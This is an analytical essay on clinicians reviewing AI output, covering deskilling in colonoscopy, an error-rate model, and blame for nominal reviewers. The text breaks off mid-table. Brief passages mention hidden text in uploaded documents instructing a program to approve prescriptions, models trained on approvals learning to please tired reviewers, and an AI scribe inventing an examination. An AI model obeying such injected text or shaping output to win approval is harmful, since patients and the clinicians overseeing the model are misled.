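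### Drafts with errors, and doctors who check everything

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a much more routine task, the review of AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors worked through a simulated inbox in which four drafts contained errors, including factual mistakes and harmful omissions. For each error, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the draft adequately, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average.

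This figure is discouraging, since the doctor has the patient's own message in front of her. But it comes from only 20 doctors and four errors, and the patients were fictional. A doctor who knew the patient might remember an allergy that the draft overlooked.

Doctors in real clinics seem warier, since they leave most such drafts unused. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots they needed to edit nearly all of the drafts they used. This is consistent with Biro and colleagues' findings, because a doctor can shorten a draft and soften its tone and still send it with the wrong dose.

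The best evidence against the account of declining review is a small study of doctors who felt bound to check everything. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a program that drafts reports on how well patients with long-term illnesses are keeping to their treatment. It shows each passage beside a chart of its data so that the doctor can check it at a glance. Three doctors reviewed 24 reports. They changed about 8% of the text on average and rated the drafts about as good as their own work, but reported no saving in time.

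Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physicians remained responsible for every statement, so they felt they had to verify each one, however good the drafts were. If most doctors behave this way, accurate software will not turn them into nominal reviewers, but it will not save them much work either.

The evidence for this is slight. The researchers asked the physicians to rate the effort saved on a scale of one to ten, where five meant no difference from writing the report themselves, but did not time the reviews. The average rating was 4.79, and the three physicians' individual averages ranged from 4 to 5.38. The researchers planted no errors in the drafts, so the study can't show whether complete checking would have caught them. Each physician also reviewed only about eight reports, whereas the doctor in the four-minute queue gets through eight cases in about half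 an hour. The physicians had little chance to learn that checking rarely turns up an error, and they had no manager who wanted them to go faster.

Even so, the study suggests that if a full check of a report takes as long as writing it, a clinic that buys such software can save the doctor's time only by having her check less than everything. This may not be true of every task. The g-AMIE reviewers did save time, but they did not have to interview the patient.

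### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about the people who monitor automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because human operators are slow and unreliable, but they leave an operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Taking over requires skill that people keep by using it, and the automation deprives the operator of that practice. The automation also tends to fail in unusual situations, which are the hardest to handle.

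So the better the machine is, the less prepared its operator will be on the rare occasions when the operator has to intervene. Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running them manually. Their successors would not have that experience, and she doubted they would be as skilled.

Medical sign-off fits this pattern fairly well. After five years of approving renewals, the physician in the invented clinic will still know that lisinopril can raise potassium, but she may have lost the habit of wondering where a missing result might be, which she exercised whenever she wrote a renewal herself. The patient needs her to have that habit on the evening when the potassium result arrives as a scanned letter.

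Mitchell and her co-authors extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents under the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a person who supervises an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or build up knowledge of the task. She loses track of the situation because she receives the results of work she did not do. Yet the agent still depends on her to notice a problem and intervene with full understanding, often at short notice.

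Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge could hardly have foreseen. Developers commonly train language models on human reactions, and may count an approval as a sign of success. A tired reviewer approves confident, fluent summaries quickly. If the developer trains the next version on those approvals, that version may learn to produce summaries that are even easier to approve, whether or not they are more accurate. In medicine, this could happen if a supplier trained its model on drafts that doctors sent unedited, as examples of good drafts. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that the loop has occurred.

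Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and its evidence is mixed. Much of its evidence on fading attention comes from software developers' reports about their own work. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity is very different from the ability to spot a wrong diagnosis. They consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

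That reply explains why supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn to do it. The slogan also conflates overseeing work with no longer doing it, which a workplace could separate. A physician who reviews the AI's renewals in the morning and writes her own in the afternoon still practises the work she oversees. On Bainbridge's reasoning, the danger comes from ceasing to do the underlying work, which often accompanies oversight.

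### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most direct evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel through a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI software can draw a box around a suspicious spot on the live picture. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, such software raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

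In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when endoscopists who have been exposed to AI work without it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Chance then determined which patients were examined with it, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

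The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. For every 100 patients these doctors examined without AI, about six more than before went home with no adenoma found.

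The study was observational, so the software may not have been the cause. Patients in the later period were randomly assigned to AI or no AI, but patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. The comparison is between one autumn and the following winter, and the winter patients may have had fewer adenomas. Staffing or workload may also have changed.

In the later period the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *AI Use in Colonoscopies Linked to Decline in Clinician Detection Skills*. That is lower than the rate the same centres had achieved earlier without AI, which makes the result harder to interpret. Perhaps the endoscopists were searching so much less carefully that the software could not make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the apparent loss of skill was due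 to the change in patients.

Three months is also a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suspected a change in behaviour, and Scientific American quotes them as saying that people may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI. Another study found that endoscopists' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box might keep searching less widely when it is off. That would be a lapse of attention that carries over from one patient to the next, and she might recover quickly if the software were removed.

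A Norwegian trial examined roughly that situation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, a figure that Norway's quality registry uses as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate.

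| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Six of the 13 endoscopists had lower rates at the end than at the start, five had higher rates and two had about the same, as one would expect if the AI had no lasting effect.

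This doesn't refute the Polish result, since Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who were still using AI on other patients in the same weeks. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, deskilling may fade after the software is removed. That would help doctors who stop using AI, but most hospitals that install such software intend to keep it.

The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Some of the less experienced endoscopists performed very few examinations in the last phase. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced ones while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it, in which case removing it would not have lowered their detection. Their results are compatible with odds of detection up to about a quarter lower after the AI period than before it, but not with the Polish estimate of a drop of nearly a third. In a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, detection without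 AI held steady over three years of AI use. Pedersen and colleagues caution that endoscopists may improve over so long a period anyway, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

Using AI may make experienced endoscopists less thorough when they work without it, but nobody has shown that it permanently damages their ability. Other kinds of review could weaken skills more. A physician who only approves AI diagnoses gets hardly any practice at her job, while an endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and looks at the bowel in every examination. The colonoscopy studies cannot show how fast the physician's skills would decline.

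### Skills that trainees never acquire

A trainee who learns medicine alongside AI may never acquire a skill that an older colleague already has and might lose. An experienced doctor who is out of practice has a skill to recover, and her hospital can compare her present results with her past ones. A trainee who has always worked with AI may perform poorly without it from the start, and her hospital has no better earlier results that would reveal the problem.

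Mitchell and colleagues warn that such people may never build the foundational knowledge they need to take over when automation fails. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises a similar concern about young emergency doctors, who have to learn to list possible diagnoses, put the life-threatening ones first and change their minds as new facts arrive. Those abilities may weaken if trainees use a language model simply to get answers. These warnings come largely from opinion papers and surveys, not from measurements of trainees' later performance.

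Researchers have measured how training with AI affects skill in colonoscopy, and the trainees did not do worse. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the first 1,000 unaided examinations by each of six endoscopists, three who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained group also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, perhaps because the software's frequent alerts had got them used to looking slowly.

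With only three people in each group, one gifted or careless trainee could account for much of the difference. The study was also retrospective and not randomized. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was on, but after adjustment for differences in their patients, they were no better without it at the end than at the start. This gives little evidence that they learned from the AI, and no evidence that it harmed their skill.

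AI might teach colonoscopy well and diagnosis badly, plausibly because of when the trainee sees its output. In colonoscopy, she is already looking at the picture when the software draws a box around a possible polyp, so she can compare what she saw with what the software marked, hundreds of times. A program that presents a finished list of diagnoses does the step she was supposed to practise. Unless she has already written her own list, she has nothing to compare it with.

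She may also be unable to judge what she is given. Sánchez reports that when experts assessed GPT-4's summaries of 184 diseases for use in teaching, they found 56% sufficient, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. An expert can discard the bad summaries, but a student would already need to know the material to see what is wrong with them. She would have the same difficulty when she began reviewing AI work professionally. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced readers most.

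Hospitals still have many senior doctors who learned to diagnose without AI, and a new system for reviewing AI diagnoses will look safer while those doctors do the checking. When they retire, their successors may hold the same licence and sign off the same work but have much less experience of diagnosing on their own.

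## Safety: when a human check reduces harm and when it does not

A law that requires a doctor to approve an AI system's output can increase the number of mistakes that reach patients. This happens if she corrects few of the system's errors and replaces some of its correct outputs with wrong ones. The argument for required review rests on four premises:

- AI systems make errors that can harm patients.
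- A clinician can recognise those errors.
- She will correct the errors she recognises.
- Her review will add few errors of its own.

### How well the premises hold

The number of errors found in AI systems' work depends a good deal on who counts them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial ambient scribes. One AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each important one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The scribe's note included a physical examination anyway, with a description of the rash.

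An error rate for a medical AI system means little unless the reader knows what was counted as an error. When the researchers told a reviewing model to be lenient instead of strict, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The scribes also had no access to a patient record, which would normally have supplied names and dates. Even excluding invented identities and dates, about a quarter of the notes contained an error.

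The clinician who made that telephone call can recognise the invented examination because she knows she did not perform one, but a physician who signs the note from another office lacks that knowledge. Software designers often try to help such a physician by showing the reasons for an output, and the FDA's exemption for decision support applies only if the software lets her review those reasons.

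Showing an AI's reasons can also make its wrong answers more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 written dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one passage supported the AI, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI persuasive may have judged its sources more favorably.

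A doctor may also let through an error she could have recognised, because haste and long runs of correct outputs make her less attentive. Or she may make the AI's work worse, as g-AMIE's reviewers did when they edited its diagnoses.

### The condition for a useful review

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *o* her wrong-override rate. After her review, two kinds of error remain: AI errors that she missed, *e*(1 − *c*), and correct outputs that she replaced with wrong ones, (1 − *e*)*o*. The final error rate is

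*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Without review it would be *e*, so review reduces errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*

To reduce errors overall, a professional who checks the software's work has to catch more errors than she adds. This is hard when the software is good, because she has many more chances to add an error than to catch one. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, she sees 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the share of wrong outputs she corrects must be more than 99 times the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides.

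The table follows an invented reviewer through 1,000 cases. She catches 25% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs.

| | AI makes 40 errors | AI makes 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors she catches | 10 | 2.5 |
| AI errors she misses | 30 | 7.5 |
| Errors she adds | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Errors after review | 39.6 | 17.4 |

Her review makes almost no difference to the number of errors with the weaker software, but raises it by nearly three quarters with the better software, although she is just as careful as before. She adds more errors than she removes when the AI's error rate is below about 3.8%.

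As the software improves, real reviewers will not keep catching errors and making wrong overrides at the same rates. A physician who comes to trust the software may override it less often, so she would make fewer wrong overrides but also catch fewer errors. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. By this arithmetic, a reviewer who approves everything neither reduces harm nor adds to it.

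### One grave error

The formula weights a delayed prescription the same as a fatal one. Suppose a minor error counts for one point of harm and a grave error for 100. Of the better software's ten errors, nine are minor and one is grave, so the total without review is 109 points. Suppose also that the reviewer adds only minor errors, such as a needless day's wait for tablets.

If the 25% of errors she catches include the grave one, 17.4 minor errors remain, worth 17.4 points. The patients suffer more errors but less than a sixth of the harm. If she catches the same share but only minor errors, 17.4 errors again remain, but one of them is grave and the total is 116.4 points.

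A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch and which they introduce. For example, a reviewer who wrongly refuses a blood thinner could cause a stroke. Serious errors are rare, which makes it hard to measure how often reviewers catch them.

### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

Researchers have compared doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, and with the AI alone. Doctors who use AI often do better than doctors who don't, but the safety case for legally requiring a doctor's approval depends on whether doctors with AI do better than the AI alone.

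*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both by nearly as much.

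Two tasks from one of those experiments show how much the benefit of human review depends on the reviewer. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They replaced its correct answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected its mistakes. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

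The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 alone scored well above physicians who could consult it. The 50 physicians took part in late 2023, and 28% of them had used a language model once or never. They typed their own questions, while the researchers had refined the instructions for GPT-4 working alone.

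In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to design a better way for clinicians and AI to work together, and tested it with 70 clinicians and the same kind of written case. The clinician and a customised GPT-4 each analysed the case, then the AI listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis before writing their own, and others saw it afterwards. The table shows the results alongside those of the other two studies, with median scores for Goh and colleagues, average scores for Everett and colleagues, and shares of correct answers for Chanda and colleagues.

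| | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Better design evidently closed most of the gap. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it, so their trial is poor evidence that the clinicians worsened the AI's results and no evidence that they improved them. Among clinicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36% after they saw the AI's analysis.

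The AI's analysis was not always independent either. In a sample of cases where it came second and had seen the clinician's answers, its list contained all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it came first. A clinician may therefore mistake a repetition of her own answers for independent confirmation.

Counts from Chanda and colleagues allow a rough test of the formula. The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up right in 31 of those, a catch rate of about 34%. The AI was right in the other 644, and the physicians ended up wrong in 67 of those, a wrong-override rate of about 10%. The physicians therefore made 128 errors, compared with the AI's 92. At those rates, they would have reduced errors only if the AI had been wrong in more than about 24% of decisions.

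These physicians, however, gave their own answers first rather than signing off an AI's work, and in 61 of the 67 cases they kept a first answer that was wrong. A physician who sees only a finished proposal has no first answer to defend and would probably override the proposal less often, accepting more correct proposals but also more wrong ones.

Neither of the 2026 trials used one of the year's strongest models. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout because a clinic could run it on its own computers. GPT-5, using the same search system, answered 93% of the larger set of questions correctly. A reviewer checking a stronger model would have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that they might wrongly change.

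In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors generalize from evidence of this kind. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a human in the loop will probably make the care worse. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Whyte may be right about what patients want, but their preference does not show which arrangement harms fewer of them.

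Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who helped write the essay, have a financial interest in the answer. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI venture, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The essay's rule about combinations is also broader than its evidence supports, since a pooled average of past experiments does not show that every form of review must fail.

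There is also evidence that human input can make AI diagnosis more accurate. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases, according to UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*. The mixed groups were the most accurate, as analytica-world reports in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Adding a less accurate member can improve a group's accuracy if its members make different mistakes. But the researchers merged the answers by a fixed method, and no physician could approve or reject the AI's answer. The result therefore supports asking doctors for an independent opinion much more strongly than it supports asking them to sign off on the AI's answer.

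### Written cases and real patients

The label "AI alone" is slightly misleading because, as Goh and colleagues point out, clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the cases. Somebody had already examined the patient, ordered the first tests and left out the irrelevant complaints. The AI's 92% was a score for reasoning about facts that people had gathered, and Goh and colleagues warn against reading it as support for diagnosis without a physician.

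Some comparisons come closer to practice. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2026), whose abstract MedicalBrief reproduces, includes second opinions on randomly selected patients from a hospital's emergency room, and the model again did better than the physicians. The researchers called for trials that follow patients forward in time. In a 2023 randomised trial that Medical Economics describes, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin is an unusually favourable case because a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the last dose was right.

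None of these studies randomly assigned real patients to an AI system alone or to the same system with a doctor's sign-off and compared the number of injuries. The legal scholar Nicholson Price has proposed testing medical AI without expert review, which would supply half of that comparison. The studies of written cases give good reason to doubt that a sign-off always makes care safer, but they cannot show that removing the sign-off would make it safer.

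### Checks that disappear

The arithmetic compares the same AI system with and without a reviewer, but a clinic without a reviewer might add other protections. The invented clinic could program its software to hold any renewal while the chart contains an unread letter, and this would have stopped the lisinopril. A manager may reject the idea because a physician looks at every renewal anyway. The physician may assume that the software has read the letters, and the pharmacist may assume that the physician has.

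Suppose such a rule would have stopped half of the weaker software's 40 errors but caused a few delays. Twenty errors would then have reached patients, compared with 39.6 if the clinic relies on the reviewer from the table instead. Her review gives false assurance, which can do harm even when she adds no errors, because other people see her signature and decide they need not check.

Legislators have also assumed that professionals will check the AI's work. California waives its AI disclaimer for messages that a person has reviewed, and a federal exemption covers decision support that a doctor can check. If the doctor does not check, the patient has neither the original protection nor the review that was meant to replace it.

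A patient who believes that a doctor made the decision may also check less carefully herself. If the clinic told the woman on lisinopril that software had renewed her tablets, she might ask whether it had used her potassium result. Because the renewal carries her physician's name, she may assume that the doctor has seen the letter and judged the tablets safe. Telling patients about the software can also cause harm, since some would stop taking a drug they need because a machine renewed it.

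### Errors that enter the record

When a doctor approves a note containing a wrong sentence, the error becomes part of the patient's medical history. The next clinician will read it as a colleague's observation, and increasingly the next AI system will too. The examination invented in the telephone consultation note could mislead someone checking months later whether the rash has changed.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how such errors spread. They took hospital records that predate language models and had an AI model reword one passage in each. In a second copy of each record, they had the model add a diagnosis that the original did not contain, worded as a possibility that nobody had confirmed or ruled out. Other AI models then summarised the patient's stay from these records.

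The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when the condition often occurs with the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. It nearly always kept "possible" or a similar qualifier. The usual automated measures of summary quality barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those would not have noticed the errors. Rates varied widely between models, and the two whose summaries of the original records scored highest for accuracy repeated the false diagnoses most often.

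A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of these reappeared, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Liu and colleagues did not ask doctors to read or approve the notes, so the experiment cannot show how many errors a reviewer would have stopped.

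It does suggest that a single missed error may deserve more weight than the formula gives it, since the same sentence can affect several later decisions. The error could also spoil later reviews. A careful physician who opens the chart to check the AI's proposal may find an old note that agrees with it, written by an AI and signed by a colleague who had ten seconds to review it. She would then pass the test of information even though the information she relied on was wrong.

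### What a doctor can add

The case for a human reviewer is strongest when she has evidence that the software lacks. A doctor who examines the patient can feel a rigid abdomen or see that a man who typed "a bit tired" is struggling to breathe. She may catch errors that cannot be found from the transcript alone. The JAMA essay also concedes that many medical decisions are tied to surgery, childbirth and other physical work.

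Other evidence never reaches the record. A family doctor may know that a patient halves his tablets to save money, or that the daughter who manages his medicines has moved away. Software could ask about such things, but the patient may not answer a question that seems unrelated to his blood pressure. Even a remote physician can learn some of this by telephone, if the clinic gives her time to call.

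People can also manipulate what the software reads. A patient might learn which answers produce a prescription for opioids, or upload a document with hidden text that tells the program to approve the request. A trick that works once will probably work in every clinic that uses the same program. The Medical Economics essay lists the unpredictable behaviour of language models under deliberate attack among its caveats. A doctor who talks to the patient may find the story odd, but one who reads only the program's summary won't see the trick that produced it.

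A human check can also help with failures that nobody has seen before. For example, an update might make the software misread the units in one laboratory's reports, raising its error rate overnight from 1% to 20%. The hypothetical reviewer, who adds 7.4 errors per 1,000 cases on an ordinary day, would then remove 42 per 1,000. At those rates, she reduces errors overall only if more than about one day in seven is that bad. But the formula leaves out her ability to stop the program. If she sees five strange potassium values in one morning, she can call the supplier and have it switched off, which protects patients whose cases she will never review.

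## Accountability: blame without knowledge or control

When an AI decision that a professional approved injures a patient, people ask who is responsible, and they may mean four different things. Suppose the patient in the invented clinic takes the renewed lisinopril for two weeks, until her heart rhythm fails and she spends a week in intensive care.

| Sense of "responsible" | Question | Possible answer in this case |
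|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose act or omission contributed to the injury? | The software's developer, the manager who set the quota, the physician, and the hospital that sent the result as a scan |
| Accountability | Who has to explain the decision and face consequences for it? | The physician, because her name is on the order |
| Blame | Who did something wrong that they could have avoided? | The manager, if somebody had warned him that ten seconds was too short |
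| Compensation | Who owes the patient money? | The clinic or its insurer |

The hospital that sent the scan helped cause the injury, but few people would blame it because sending scans is ordinary practice. An employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake without having made one itself. The physician's signature identifies the person to ask first, but people can easily mistake it for the answer to all four questions.

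### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody planned it that way.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and switched off pumps that the safety system had started. Managers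 had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the public account left out the people who had designed the control room and neglected the pipes.

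Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, let the aircraft stall. The pilots made a fatal mistake, but they had to take over a task they seldom practised, as in Bainbridge's irony.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The driver was looking down towards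 her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Uber had made the driver the last safeguard. It had disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, and its own system left emergency braking to her. Five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), Uber had cut its test drivers from two per car to one. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency" and found that Uber had not taken effective measures against it.

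The NTSB nevertheless named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Its findings do not assign legal fault, but the criminal consequences fell even more heavily on her. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Arizona charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

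Elish opens her article with this crash, but Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least soften the impact. Vasquez could see the road and brake, so she deserved some blame. Her blame does not reduce Uber's, because the company put one person in a monotonous job, removed the backup and could have predicted that her attention would drift.

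### From developers to doctors

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to British medicine. A liability sink is a person who absorbs legal responsibility for a system's errors without having had real control over them. The paper's example is a program that recommends starting insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can accept or replace the recommendation, but may not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The program's advice may also make her doubt her own assessment. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

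Lawton and colleagues point out that even when the employer pays the compensation, it usually pays because somebody has found the clinician at fault. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford's teaching hospitals, described himself in the paper's competing interests as "a potential liability sink".

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) argues that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

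This endocrinologist's review is more than nominal, because she scanned the neck herself and is competent to judge what she saw. The developer could fairly reply that nobody is better placed to catch the tool's mistake. But the tool has made it riskier for her to act on a correct judgement. If she orders a needless biopsy, it will probably be seen as caution, but if she misses a cancer, there will be a record that she dismissed a warning. The developer is little affected by either outcome, so it has less reason to reduce false alarms.

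Other critics make the same complaint about institutions. Nicholson Price writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that giving physicians final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". A *Lancet* paper summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* argues that current governance assigns responsibility to individuals and hides the institution's part in the harm.

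### Is it unfair to blame the reviewer?

Blaming a nominal reviewer for an AI's error is arguably unfair. A person deserves blame for an error only if they could have known about it and prevented it, and a nominal reviewer could do neither.

The argument that nominal reviewers are blamed without knowledge or control applies to those whose working conditions made their review meaningless, but not to all of them. Peter LoDuca didn't know that the cases in his brief were invented, but only because he hadn't checked them. In a commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande and two co-authors list what a clinician needs for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A hospital that withholds any of these is in a poor position to blame the clinician for the result.

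The physician who renewed the lisinopril could have opened this patient's chart, but she did not have time to open all 120. If a proper reading takes four minutes, she could have read five charts in her twenty minutes. If she had picked those five at random, the chance of including this patient's would have been about 4%. It would be harsh to blame her for missing it.

She did choose to sign, and if the software presents the click as a statement that she has reviewed the chart, she makes a false statement dozens of times an evening. She deserves blame for that even if no patient is harmed, but making a false statement is a different wrong from causing the injury. Her alternatives that evening were also poor. She could have rejected renewals she had no reason to think wrong or left them in the queue, and either way patients might have run out of medicines they need.

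She could have refused the workload in the months before. How much she is to blame for not doing so depends on what she risked by refusing and whether it would have helped anyone. A partner who owns part of the clinic can change the quota, but a newly qualified doctor whose visa depends on the job risks a great deal, and the patients gain nothing if the clinic gives her queue to somebody else the next day. Still, she had safer options than resigning, such as telling the manager in writing that ten seconds was too short or asking which documents the program does not read. If she did neither for a year, she deserves some blame for keeping quiet. The manager does too, because he could have worked out for himself that twenty minutes for 120 items leaves ten seconds each.

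A third objection is that the clinic pays her to carry this duty. Payment can justify making someone compensate a victim, as an insurer does after a fire it didn't cause. A doctor could likewise agree to bear a financial risk, though she could set a fair price for it only if she knew how often the software was wrong. Her salary cannot make her blameworthy for something she could not have known. It does oblige her to review carefully, but then the clinic has to give her time to do it.

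### Does responsibility make doctors check?

Blaming reviewers might protect patients by making reviewers more careful, even if the blame is unfair. Liu and Wu (2026) tested part of this idea in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited 105 physicians through a Chinese online platform and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning and could revise their own diagnosis if it differed from the AI's.

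The physicians were randomly assigned to four equal groups. One group read that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that responsibility was equally shared. A third group was reminded of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed. The control group received no such instructions.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
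|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
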